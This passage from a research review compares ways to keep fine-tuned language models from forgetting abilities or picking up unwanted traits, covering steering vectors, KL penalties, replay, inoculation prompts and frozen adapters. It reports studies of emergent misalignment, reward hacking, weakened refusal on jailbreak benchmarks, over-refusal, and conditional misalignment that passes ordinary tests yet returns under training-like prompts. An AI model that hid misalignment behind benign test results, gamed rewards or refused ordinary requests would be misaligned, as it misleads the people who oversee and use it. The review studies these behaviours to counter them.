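for a chosen constant κ. A batch with a loss of 4 then gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1. In practice they smooth the loss over recent batches and cap the rate. They call the method FINCH.

They tested it by teaching models facts about 200 invented authors. The table shows accuracy on questions about these invented authors and the average change on four general tests, with settings tuned for each method.

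| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: old abilities | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Squared weight penalty | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

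A uniformly small learning rate prevented most of the forgetting, but also more than half of the learning on Qwen3-4B. FINCH prevented most of the forgetting without this loss of learning. On MMLU alone, Qwen3-4B lost 19.6 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.8 with FINCH. Summed over both models and three kinds of task, the losses fell from 61.9 points to 3.9, which Prashant and colleagues report as a 93% reduction. The model's stated confidence still became less accurate with FINCH, though less so than after ordinary fine-tuning.

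The loss is usually highest at the beginning, so FINCH resembles a long learning-rate warmup. A fixed schedule that begins equally slowly might do nearly as well. FINCH doesn't refer to the original weights or to old data, yet it preserved far more MMLU points than any vector has so far. A fair baseline for an offset therefore needs a well-chosen learning-rate schedule, not just a lower rate.

The bound also suggests how an offset might protect general ability. A vector that makes the training answers more likely lowers the initial loss, which should make the early steps smaller and less harmful. The vector that Tiejin Chen and colleagues built from the difference between reference answers and the model's own might work this way. On-policy sampling also lowers the initial loss, but by changing the data instead of the model. The strong "evil" vectors that best prevent evil behaviour often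 raise the initial loss, so by the same reasoning they should make forgetting worse. An "evil" vector would probably also make correct medical answers less likely, in which case the bound doesn't explain Runjin Chen's MMLU result. But the bound is only an upper limit, and comparing gradient sizes with and without the vector would be a more direct test.

### Vectors that stay in the model

A developer can also freeze all the weights, train only a vector, and leave it in the deployed model. This is an extreme form of parameter-efficient training. It resembles BitFit, an older method that trains the network's existing biases, but *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that the two learn differently. A vector added to the residual stream receives the gradient directly, while a bias inside a layer receives it through the rest of that layer's computations.

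Learned vectors can be competitive with LoRA. Meral and colleagues compared them with LoRA adapters of the same size for reproducing the effects of reinforcement learning. They found no detectable difference on three image and video models. On a fourth, Wan2.1, the vectors recovered 111.9% of the gain from reinforcement learning and the adapter recovered 69.7%. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* attributes its vectors' success on mathematics to abilities the model already had, and Gröger and colleagues explained their vectors' success in a similar way.

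In the linear example, a learned vector ends at d = (4, 3), so the deployed model has the side effect as well as the skill. Switching the vector off restores the original model exactly. A preventative vector of (0, 3) avoids the side effect, but the skill is then in the weights, so removing the vector doesn't undo the training or restore any capabilities lost during it.

A vector that stays in place can still harm general ability while it is on. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, computed vectors from three models' own mistakes by subtracting activations on wrong answers from those on correct ones, then added the vectors at inference time. The best variant improved accuracy by 10.1% on tests of social bias and by 34.8% on tests of truthfulness and sycophancy, but the vectors gave no consistent gain on knowledge and reasoning. Most vectors hardly changed MMLU scores, but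 those for truthfulness and sycophancy, which produced the largest gains in behaviour, lowered them substantially.

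## Which method keeps the most while still learning the task?

Most of the results come from separate studies with different models, data and tests, so we can't rank the methods by their published numbers. A few experiments compare offsets with other methods using the same model and training data. These experiments also help address the objection that offsets preserve more only because the model learns less.

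### Five methods on four harmful data sets

For *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. They compared five defences:

- the "evil" vector at c = 5
- a KL penalty on the training data (β = 0.1)
- LDIFS, the penalty on squared activation distance
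- an inoculation prompt telling the model it is an evil, malicious assistant
- ordinary chat data mixed in, equal to 5% of the training set

They first chose the chat data at random. In a second version, they scored each chat answer by how much harder it was for misaligned models to predict than for the original model:

score = (loss under misaligned models − loss under original model) / (loss under original model + ε)

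where ε is a small constant that keeps very easy answers from dominating. They mixed in the answers with the highest scores, after removing refusals. The misaligned models came from the other three data sets, so the selection did not depend on having seen the harmful data in advance.

The table averages the results over the four data sets, with one run for each.

| Training | Misaligned answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Harmful answers in the training domain |
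|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| "Evil" vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random chat data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected chat data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The last column measures how well the model learned to give bad legal advice. Few developers want a model that does this, but a defence that stops the model from learning it may also stop it from learning something useful. The vector and the KL penalty almost eliminated misalignment on general questions and kept the model coherent, but both reduced learning substantially. Selected chat data prevented nearly as much misalignment without reducing learning, though the model lost more coherence.

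LDIFS had almost no effect on any measure, and changing its strength by a factor of 100 made little difference. It didn't reduce learning, so the penalty was probably too weak to matter at any of these strengths. These results are poor evidence against penalizing activation drift in language models.

The source of the replayed text again mattered a lot with chat data. With random chat data equal to half of the training set, 26.4% of general answers were incoherent, more than after ordinary fine-tuning. The figure was 13.3% when the original model had written the answers to the same kind of prompts.

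In the 32-billion-parameter model, the vector reduced learning much more. Harmful answers in the training domain fell from 44.4% to 13.1% on average, and from 64.3% to 3.2% on the medical data. Adding 5% of the original model's own chat answers left the average at 42.9%, while misalignment on general questions fell from 30.3% to 5.1% and incoherence from 7.7% to 1.8%. Adding chat answers therefore looks like a better compromise here than a vector at c = 5, although a weaker vector might have done better.

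### Comparing methods at equal learning

Kaczér and colleagues also tried the vector and the KL penalty at other strengths on the smaller model, so we can compare settings at which it learned about equally. The medical data give the best result for the vector:

| Training on medical data | Misaligned, general | Incoherent, general | Harmful medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.8% | 11.2% | 51.7% |
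| "Evil" vector, c = 1 | 2.5% | 2.8% | 52.6% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.03 | 10.3% | 2.9% | 52.5% |

The steered model gave as many harmful medical answers as the ordinary one, but its misalignment on general questions was only an eighth as high. However, only coherent answers could count as harmful, and the ordinary model gave many more incoherent medical answers. Among coherent medical answers, 76% were harmful after ordinary training, 57% with the vector and 66% with the KL penalty. The steered model therefore learned somewhat less, but this can hardly explain such a large drop in misalignment.

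On the legal data, the vector had no such advantage. With the vector at c = 2, 8.9% of the model's legal answers were harmful and 3.4% of its general answers were misaligned. With the KL penalty at β = 0.1, the figures were 9.2% and 3.0%. Ordinary training produced 22.7% harmful legal answers, so both methods prevented more than half of the learning. The KL penalty also kept the model more coherent, with 1.8% of general answers incoherent, compared with 8.8% for the vector. The pattern was the same on the security data at c = 3 and β = 0.1.

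The code data looked like the best evidence that a vector protects coherence, because at c = 5 the model learned normally and stayed coherent. The other strengths make this result less convincing:

| Strength of "evil" vector, code data | Incoherent general answers | Harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0% | 51.6% |
| 1 | 55.1% | 51.5% |
| 1.5 | 50.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 51.1% |
| 3 | 26.2% | 50.2% |
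| 5 | 3.4% | 51.3% |

Learning stayed almost constant, but incoherence nearly tripled at the weakest strength and fell below 17% only at the strongest. Each strength was run only once, so we can't tell how much of this is noise. A KL penalty at β = 0.03 gave 0.6% incoherent answers with 50.2% harmful code, so on these data a well-chosen penalty preserved coherence at least as well as the vector.

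### The capital-letters test

A harmless habit gives a cleaner measure of lost learning because nobody has reason to want the defence to block it. In Grant and colleagues' capital-letters test, the vector at c = 2 reduced the share of capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%.

They used the test to choose comparable strengths for vectors and inoculation prompts. When each example was given a prompt drawn at random from a set of three, 54.8% of letters were capitals, the closest match to the vector at c = 2. The evil scores were similar, at 31.5 with the prompts and 37.5 with the vector, compared with 91.9 without a defence. Using the same prompt for every example almost eliminated the evil behaviour, but only 2.4% of letters were capitals, about as many as in ordinary text. Prompts and vectors therefore have a similar trade-off between suppressing the trait and learning the habit.

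How selective the vector is depends on its strength. The scores given earlier correspond to these reductions:

| Strength | Reduction in evil score | Reduction in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 2% |
| 2 | 65% | 41% |
| 3 | 80% | 88% |

At c = 1, the vector removes a third of the evil behaviour and barely weakens the harmless habit. At c = 3, it suppresses the habit more than the evil behaviour it was built to target. On these data, the objection that offsets make the model learn less therefore holds for strong vectors but mostly not for weak ones.

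It is less clear why a vector for evil blocks capital letters at all. Grant and colleagues found the reverse effect with prompts: a fixed prompt containing only an instruction to use capital letters reduced the evil score to 18% of its undefended level. Every training example was both evil and in capital letters, so anything that accounts for one feature may keep the model from learning the other. If so, the side effect should be smaller when the trait and the useful behaviour don't always occur together.

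Some of the lost learning may only be delayed. With the three-prompt set, the model had learned 9% as much capitalization as the undefended model after one pass through the data, and 51% as much after three. The amount learned also depends on the training recipe. A fixed "evil" prompt left 2% of the capitalization under Grant and colleagues' usual recipe, but 39% under one with a smaller adapter, a learning rate ten times higher, a single pass and a loss computed only on the answers. A developer would have to measure how much a defence reduces learning under their own recipe.

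### Altered arithmetic and Faroese

Kaczér and colleagues also trained on two harmless tasks, using the strengths they had chosen on the harmful data. One task was arithmetic with altered symbols. In the simplest altered version, "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so 4 + 2 is 8. The other task was answering questions about passages in Faroese, which rarely appears in the data used to train chat models, so the model had much to learn.

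| Training | Ordinary arithmetic | Altered arithmetic (average of three versions) | Faroese questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 0.3% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.0% | 34.0% | 41.60% |
| "Evil" vector | 36.8% | 35.3% | 48.80% |
| KL penalty | 48.2% | 0.3% | 44.55% |
| LDIFS | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.45% |
| Inoculation prompt | 35.9% | 35.6% | 43.00% |
| Selected chat data | 37.1% | 35.7% | 40.30% |

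The KL penalty completely prevented the model from learning the altered arithmetic, which requires answers that are very unlikely under the original model. The vector did not impair this learning. The KL penalty did best on ordinary arithmetic, where staying close to the original model doesn't hinder learning. A weaker penalty might have let the model learn the altered versions, since β = 0.01 hardly reduced learning on the harmful data.

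*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a KL penalty can hold a model back even when training finds the best possible solution. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. Under the formula given earlier for reward training with a KL penalty, the best possible model is right with probability

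0.4 e^(1/β) / (0.4 e^(1/β) + 0.6)

At β = 0.5 this is 83%, so the penalty also preserves some wrong answers. The proposed alternative compares the two models' right answers separately from their wrong ones. A model could then stop giving wrong answers without penalty, as long as its preferences among the right ones stayed the same.

The Faroese result is the best evidence that an offset need not reduce learning. Kaczér and colleagues repeated it five times at each strength. Average accuracy rose from 40.68% without a vector to 42.52% at c = 1, 45.12% at c = 2, 47.40% at c = 3 and 48.91% at c = 5. The standard deviation between runs was about one point or less, so the 8.2-point gain at c = 5 is not noise. An inoculation prompt also raised accuracy, but only by 2.5 points.

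They don't know why this happened, but suggest that the vector may act as a regularizer that prevents overfitting, or that the gain may be peculiar to their setup. Their listed training settings specify a single pass through the data, which makes overfitting less likely than several passes would. The controls proposed earlier for Runjin Chen's experiment, a lower learning rate and a random vector, would help here too.

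The score measures the task the model was trained on, so it isn't direct evidence of reduced forgetting. The original model scored zero but may still have understood some Faroese, because only exact matches counted and a correct answer in a full sentence could have scored nothing. Perhaps training damages some of the reading ability that the task depends on, and the vector limits this damage. Testing the same models on reading comprehension in English or Danish would be a simple way to check.

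### Why reinforcement learning might fail

The vector did badly when Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 school mathematics problems and tested it without the vector on held-out problems. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.33% |
| GRPO | 90.66% |
| GRPO with "evil" vector, c = 1 | 66.00% |
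| GRPO with "evil" vector, c = 5 | 38.33% |
| GRPO with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 87.66% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompt | 91.00% |
| GRPO with 20% chat data | 93.66% |

At c = 1, the model gained nothing on average. At c = 5, it lost 28 points on an ability it had before training, the clearest case in these comparisons of an offset causing capability forgetting. The standard deviation between runs was about 10 points at each strength, but both averages are far below ordinary GRPO's.

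A likely explanation, though still a conjecture, is that the vector spoils the model's own training data. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its own answers, and here it did so while the vector was active. GRPO samples several answers to each problem, four in this experiment, and compares their rewards:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

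Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all four answers are wrong, comparing them gives no information about how to get the problem right. This fits the accuracy during training, which was 92.9% for ordinary GRPO, 0.0% with the vector at c = 1 and 10.7% at c = 5.

Most of the reward was for following the required format and writing well-formed numbers, so answers could receive different rewards even when all were wrong. The model may therefore have learned habits that raised its reward with the vector present but hurt it once the vector was removed. It may also have learned to compensate for the vector, as in the linear example, since solving mathematics problems presumably doesn't require the evil trait.

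The inoculation prompt did no harm, so the difficulty is probably not the evil behaviour itself. A model told to be malicious can still do arithmetic, while adding a vector directly to its activations may disrupt the calculation or the format. However, accuracy during training was lower at c = 1 than at c = 5, which doesn't fit this explanation well because a weaker vector should do less damage. Two simple experiments would help: measuring how well the untrained model solves problems with the vector added, and sampling answers without the vector but adding it when calculating the weight update.

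### Frozen adapters in nine setups

Riché and colleagues warn that a defence can look good simply because it stops the model from learning anything, or because it stops the model from generalizing what it learns beyond the training domain. The second problem applies to the harmful data sets above, where learning is measured on a narrow task (giving bad medical advice) and the unwanted effect is generalization from that task. A method that blocked all such generalization would do well on that test, but few developers would want it.

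To avoid this problem, they used data with two traits that both generalize, one wanted and one not. In one setup, for example, the data gave reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to answer in French on any subject without becoming broadly misaligned. There were nine such setups, and the researchers measured how much of the wanted trait survived:

retention = (wanted trait with the defence − before training) / (wanted trait after clean training − before training)

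Clean training used data that showed only the wanted trait. If clean training raises the wanted trait from 10% to 90% and training with a defence raises it to 70%, the defence keeps 60 of the 80 percentage points gained, so retention is 0.75. The unwanted trait is scaled in a similar way, with ordinary training on the mixed data scoring 1. Both measures are limited to between 0 and 1.

Inoculation adapters replace the fixed vector with a LoRA adapter. This adapter is first trained on separate data that show only the unwanted trait. It is then frozen and attached while a second adapter learns the task, and discarded afterward. Unlike a vector, an adapter can respond differently to different inputs, so it can supply a trait that isn't a constant shift. Two variants add trainable gates that can weaken the frozen adapter on each token. In one variant, the gates also strengthen the task adapter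 as they weaken the frozen one.

The plain frozen adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but retained less of the wanted one than preventative steering or inoculation prompting. Gating only the frozen adapter retained about as much of the wanted trait as steering and suppressed the unwanted one more strongly. Gating both adapters retained about as much as ordinary training and suppressed about as much as steering. Confidence intervals were wide and results varied greatly between setups, so these differences may not hold elsewhere. A random frozen adapter of the same size had almost no effect, which matches what Grant and colleagues found for random vectors.

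The KL penalty did worst overall, even though the researchers picked the best of three strengths for each setup. They applied it to unrelated, neutral text, where it discourages any change in behaviour. A model that should answer in French everywhere has to change its behaviour on that text too, so the penalty works against the goal. Someone trying to prevent forgetting usually wants a model that learns its task and otherwise stays the same. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which method best preserves general ability.

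In one setup, the unwanted trait was a new capability. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on French text written in a cipher, and it was supposed to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. A prompt can't elicit an ability the model doesn't have, and inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher. All three kinds of inoculation adapter largely prevented this. Prompts could not reliably elicit the traits in this setup and two others, and steering worked well in two of the three.

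### Small effects on few questions

A research fellow in the SPAR programme compared steering with inoculation prompting in 2026 and found that steering usually suppressed unwanted traits at least as well. In one setting, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model learned mathematics from examples in which the user always proposed a correct solution, so the model could learn to agree with whatever the user proposed. Steering with a vector built from prompts close to the training task produced less sycophancy than inoculation prompting, without reducing accuracy on problems where the user proposed no answer. A vector built from more general prompts did worse than inoculation prompting.

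Two other settings used emergent misalignment, and both methods appeared to eliminate it. A commenter objected that there was little to eliminate, since the undefended models gave misaligned answers only 1.4% and 2.6% of the time. The test also had only eight questions, and sampling more answers to them improves the estimate for those questions but adds hardly any evidence about others. A single question that produced misaligned answers 11% of the time would give an overall rate of 1.4% even if the other seven produced none. The commenter also noted that in the original study of emergent misalignment, the rate fell by about two thirds on a new set of questions.

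The same objection partly applies to Kaczér and colleagues, who asked the same eight questions in three formats each. It matters most for their code data, where only 4.0% of the undefended model's answers were misaligned. The drop on the legal data, from about 25% to 1%, is harder to attribute to a few unusual questions.

### What the comparisons leave out

These comparisons mostly measure unwanted traits, coherence and learning of the training task, so they provide little evidence of how well each method preserves broad capabilities. A model that stays polite and coherent may still have lost knowledge of history or the ability to program. Comparing such losses would require general test scores from before and after training for every method. Kaczér and colleagues acknowledge that a limited computing budget kept them from running broad language benchmarks.

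Even when a study reports general scores, a comparison run is needed to tell whether the training method limited forgetting. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write code in FORM, a computer algebra language, using LoRA on a compressed copy of the model and adjusting weights equal to 0.5% of the total. MMLU fell from 76.5% to 73.9%, school mathematics from 92.0% to 90.5% and general programming from 63.4% to 62.8%. The study concludes that LoRA prevented serious forgetting. The model did lose little, but only a full fine-tuning run on the same data could show that LoRA was the reason.

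Among methods with direct measurements, two have the best evidence for preserving general ability without giving up much learning: replay combined with a weak KL penalty, and learning rates that adapt to the loss. Offsets have better evidence for blocking a known trait. No experiment has compared all three on the same task. The table lists the most relevant results for each method, including those from earlier sections.

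| Method | What it constrains | Data needed | Cost to learning | Direct evidence on forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation offset | No distance from the original; shifts what the weights must supply | Answers with and without the trait | None on altered arithmetic or Faroese; new facts fell from 93% to 79%; failed with GRPO | MMLU 72.3% against 68.8% in one pair of runs; little change with strength in Tang and colleagues and *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* |
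| Inoculation prompt | No distance from the original; supplies the trait in words | A prompt that elicits the trait | Capitals fell from 99.4% to 54.8% with three prompts; none with GRPO | No general test scores in these comparisons |
| Frozen adapter | No distance from the original; supplies the trait through extra weights | Text showing only the unwanted trait | Plain version retains less of the wanted trait than steering | No general test scores in these comparisons |
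| Concept ablation | Chosen directions in the activations | Training data or chat answers, plus someone to interpret directions | Insecure code still learned | No general test scores in these comparisons |
| KL penalty | Output probabilities | New task's inputs or neutral text | Blocked altered arithmetic at β = 0.1 | Weak penalty cut forgetting from 15.4 to 8.4 points in Riemer and colleagues |
| Replay | Loss on old or similar data | Web text or the model's own answers | Almost none in Riemer and colleagues | Forgetting cut from 15.4 to 5.4 points, or to 2.8 with a weak KL penalty |
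| Weight penalty | Distance from the original weights | None, or a little old data for importances | Small when weak; large when strong and unweighted | Weak penalty preserved about 2.5 points in Sliwa and colleagues |
| Activation penalty | Distance from the original activations | New task's inputs | Small | Strong in image classifiers; no general test scores for LDIFS in language models |
| LoRA | Rank of the weight change | None | Can learn less from large data sets | Mixed; depends on rank and learning rate |
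| Loss-adaptive learning rate | Size of each step | None | Almost none | MMLU loss cut from 19.6 to 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B in Prashant and colleagues |

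## What does the forgetting evidence mean for training done for safety?

Developers are less likely to adopt a safety method if it makes their models worse at ordinary work. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define as

alignment tax = general score before safety training − general score after it

An offset that kept unwanted traits out and preserved general ability would reduce the capability that models lose in safety training. The size of that loss depends on the test, though. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be safer in two stages, its MMLU score fell by 2 points, while its score for following instructions (IFEval) fell by 24. MMLU also doesn't measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

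### Refusal when MMLU stays level

Tang and colleagues tested refusal in the models they had trained with "sycophantic" and "hallucination" vectors, whose MMLU scores hardly changed with the vector's strength. The table shows the attack success rate on HarmBench, which is the share of harmful requests a model fulfils, so lower is safer.

| Model | Hallucination data, no vector | Hallucination data, c = 3 | Sycophancy data, no vector | Sycophancy data, c = 3 |
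|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% | 48% |

Without a vector, attack success was 43 to 53 points higher after training on hallucination data than after training the same model on sycophancy data. Hallucination data therefore seem to weaken refusal. *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* suggests this may happen because a model trained to state things it doesn't know becomes more willing to produce uncertain content in general. That willingness might extend to harmful requests.

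Adding the "hallucination" vector during training reversed most of this effect, although it did little to reduce hallucination itself. Most of the change in refusal had occurred by c = 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. On Llama, attack success was lowest, at 14.5%, when c = 2.25 and rose again at higher values.

Two other tests did not always agree with HarmBench. On the hallucination data, scores on StrongREJECT, which grades harmful answers with a rubric, fell along with HarmBench scores, but the steered Qwen models still complied with 25–30% (7B) and 37–43% (14B) of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The tests disagreed more on the sycophancy data, where steering the 14B model left its HarmBench score unchanged, lowered its StrongREJECT score from 67% to 61% and raised its XSTest compliance from 42% to 59%. A developer who ran only one of these tests could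 conclude that the vector had no effect, helped or did harm, depending on the test. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the smaller shifts may be noise, but a drop from 72.3% to 4.4% almost certainly isn't.

### Protected refusal or an entangled vector

Tang and colleagues suggest that steering may counteract the erosion of refusal caused by hallucination data. If so, the offset would be protecting refusal from being forgotten during fine-tuning, with a far larger effect than any offset has had on MMLU. They also suggest that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. In that case, adding a vector would change refusal whether or not fine-tuning eroded it.

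Attack success in the original models would help to separate these explanations, but the study doesn't report it. If steering only prevented erosion, attack success shouldn't fall below its original level. The steered Qwen models ended at 4.4% and 6.3%, far below the 20% and 48% measured after ordinary training on sycophancy data. Unless the sycophancy data also weakened refusal considerably, the steered models refuse more than the originals did. This looks like overcompensation along a direction that includes refusal. Llama better fits the explanation that steering only prevented erosion, because even its lowest rate was above the 8.2% it reached after ordinary training on sycophancy data.

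Both explanations could be right. In the linear example, a vector can cancel only a shift that it overlaps with, so a "hallucination" vector could protect refusal only if the two were related. Entanglement may make this protection possible, but too large a coefficient would then cause a new change instead of protecting refusal.

One test would be to add the "hallucination" vector while training a model on its own answers. These answers should not erode refusal, so if attack success fell below the original model's level, the vector would be the cause. *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* trained models this way but measured traits and MMLU, not refusal.

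A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of 0%, so a low rate is not always good. XSTest includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, which can reveal excessive refusal, but Tang and colleagues report results only for the unsafe prompts. Stable MMLU scores show that the model doesn't refuse everything, but it could have started refusing many reasonable questions about medicines or computer security.

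### When safety training causes the forgetting

Training a model to be safer can damage its existing abilities. Sun and colleagues treat this as a continual learning problem, with safety as the new task and general ability as the old one. Their method, OGPSA, uses a small set of general examples to find weight changes that would affect old abilities, then removes those changes from each safety update.

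For a small weight change Δ, the loss on the general examples changes by approximately g_ref·Δ, where g_ref is the gradient of that loss. This product is zero if Δ is perpendicular to g_ref, so OGPSA removes the safety gradient's component along g_ref, just as concept ablation removes a component from activations. If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and g_ref points along the second axis, the model learns only from (3, 0). With several sets of general examples, OGPSA removes the safety gradient's component in the span of their gradients.

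Sun and colleagues trained on 10,000 safety examples and compared OGPSA with several alternatives. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised safety training. In this table, a higher StrongREJECT score means safer responses. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, which small models rarely get right.

| Training | StrongREJECT | MMLU | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
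| None | 44.8 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 90.5 | 72.0 | 57.3 | 0.8 |
| LoRA | 95.5 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 0.7 |
| Averaging weights with the original | 66.7 | 72.6 | 61.7 | 2.2 |
| Replay | 70.4 | 69.9 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| OGPSA | 87.4 | 73.2 | 63.0 | 3.6 |

Ordinary training lowered the IFEval score by 7 points. OGPSA recovered most of that loss but scored about 3 points lower on safety. Averaging weights preserved instruction following fairly well but undid about half of the safety gain. Surprisingly, replay did worse than ordinary training on both safety and instruction following, perhaps partly because it used 10,000 answers from a public data set instead of the model's own.

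The results were less favourable for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when Sun and colleagues followed supervised training with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. OGPSA reduced the loss on IFEval from 24 points to 10. But on WildChat, one of the four safety tests, the score rose from 15.8 to 45.8 with OGPSA and to 59.4 with ordinary training, so the safety gain was nearly a third smaller with OGPSA.

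Sun and colleagues summarize their results with an average gain, which rose from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen after both training stages. This figure exaggerates OGPSA's advantage because it averages the relative changes on ten tests, so a small change on a test with very low scores has a large effect. The SimpleQA score rose from 0.53% to 3.03%, which accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement. The rise in IFEval from 51.9% to 64.0% is more convincing. Sun and colleagues recommend looking at the individual tests.

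The protection covers only what the general examples represent. In preference training on Qwen, using only examples of helpful answers left the SimpleQA score at 1.94%, while adding examples of truthful answers raised it to 3.35%. The protected directions also go out of date as the weights change. When OGPSA never recalculated them, the score fell to 1.50%, no better than without protection. Recalculating them takes time. Supervised training took 1 hour 49 minutes normally, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay.

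An activation offset would be harder to use for this purpose. If most safety examples teach refusal, the desired behaviour may be close to a constant shift in activations, and a vector that supplied refusal during training would stop the model from learning it. A developer could instead try a vector for a side effect, such as refusing harmless requests. That vector would have to overlap very little with justified refusal, but the results with the "hallucination" vector suggest such separation is difficult.

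### Traits that return with the training context

A model can pass ordinary safety tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful chat answers. On general questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When they asked the same questions but required a code-like format, 25.0% were. With only 20% insecure code, the rate was still 22.3%.

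Replay, which mixes ordinary data into the training set, has some of the best evidence for preserving general ability, but it can make misalignment disappear from standard tests without removing it. Fine-tuning on helpful answers afterwards had the same weakness, even with 10,000 examples. Capability tests may not reveal the problem either. In a similar experiment with harmful recipes, a conditionally misaligned model answered TruthfulQA questions as accurately as the original model.

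Inoculation prompting also left misalignment that could resurface under prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning, but it didn't disappear. The inoculation prompt itself doesn't always reliably trigger the misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some of the protection survived even when that prompt was present at test time.

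Preventative steering might leave fewer triggers, because it adds no phrase to the training prompts that a user could later repeat. But most of the evil behaviour that remained after steering depended on the training system prompt. Grant and colleagues found the same after inoculation prompting, where switching to a new system prompt lowered the score from 31.6 to 1.2. With either defence, the trait would return for anyone who used the original system prompt.

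In the SPAR comparison introduced earlier, steering led to less conditional misbehaviour than inoculation prompting in most settings. The two methods did about equally well when the data taught models to cheat on tasks. Part of the comparison put the inoculation prompt back at test time, which restores the training context for an inoculated model but not for a steered one, so the fellow also tested with the vector put back. This is a fairer test in principle, but the vector elicited little misalignment even in models trained without a defence. The low rates in steered models are therefore only weak evidence that steering prevents conditional misbehaviour.

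Riché and colleagues looked for less obvious triggers by testing prompts that contradicted the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. In three setups, such prompts often brought the trait back after inoculation prompting. They found no new triggers like these with the plain frozen adapter, but found some with the gated versions. They also ran an extended search that included preventative steering. They describe its conclusions as similar but don't discuss steering separately.

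Direct requests could still elicit the unwanted trait after every form of inoculation that Riché and colleagues discuss and, to a lesser extent, after fine-tuning on clean data. They suspect that fine-tuning itself removes some of the model's refusal training. If so, a defence can keep a trait from appearing unprompted while the model becomes easier to misuse, so refusal is again an ability worth protecting from forgetting.

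Forgetting can also make a defence look better than it is. A commenter on the SPAR comparison pointed out that a model that has become worse at following instructions will also be worse at obeying a request to misbehave. Low conditional misbehaviour is good evidence for a defence only if the model still follows harmless instructions as well as before.

The reverse mistake is also possible, because wanted behaviour can become tied to the training context. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* describes models that learned to answer in French from data that also taught an unwanted trait. With one fixed inoculation prompt, the models hardly used French once the prompt was removed. Using thousands of rephrased prompts restored the French, but in most of the other setups rephrasing brought back the unwanted trait as well. A fixed vector could have a similar effect. The steered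 model that learned about 140 fewer new facts than the ordinary one may have learned some of those missing facts in a form that depends on the vector. Repeating the questions with the vector restored would test this.

### Use in production

Dubiński and colleagues write that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production, in reinforcement learning for its models. Riché and colleagues cite a 75–90% reduction in the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). No laboratory seems to have publicly reported using preventative steering in production, though a brief mention in one of the many system cards, the documents that accompany new models, would be easy to miss.

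The results so far give laboratories little reason to switch to steering. Production training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, and steering with the "evil" vector prevented a small model from improving at mathematics during reinforcement learning. An inoculation prompt is also easier to add, since it changes only the text, not the model's internal computations.

Anthropic reports that nearly all the reinforcement-learning environments it used to train Claude 4 for harmlessness were chats without tools. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts substantially reduced misaligned behaviour when the model acted as an agent, even though the tools were no use for the requests. This suggests that safe behaviour learned in one kind of context may not fully carry over to others, and that variety in training helps. A developer could also vary the system prompts during preventative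 steering, but would have to check that this didn't also make the remaining trait more general.

### What a developer would need to measure

For general ability, the controls and tests proposed earlier for Runjin Chen's medical experiment cover most of what a developer needs.

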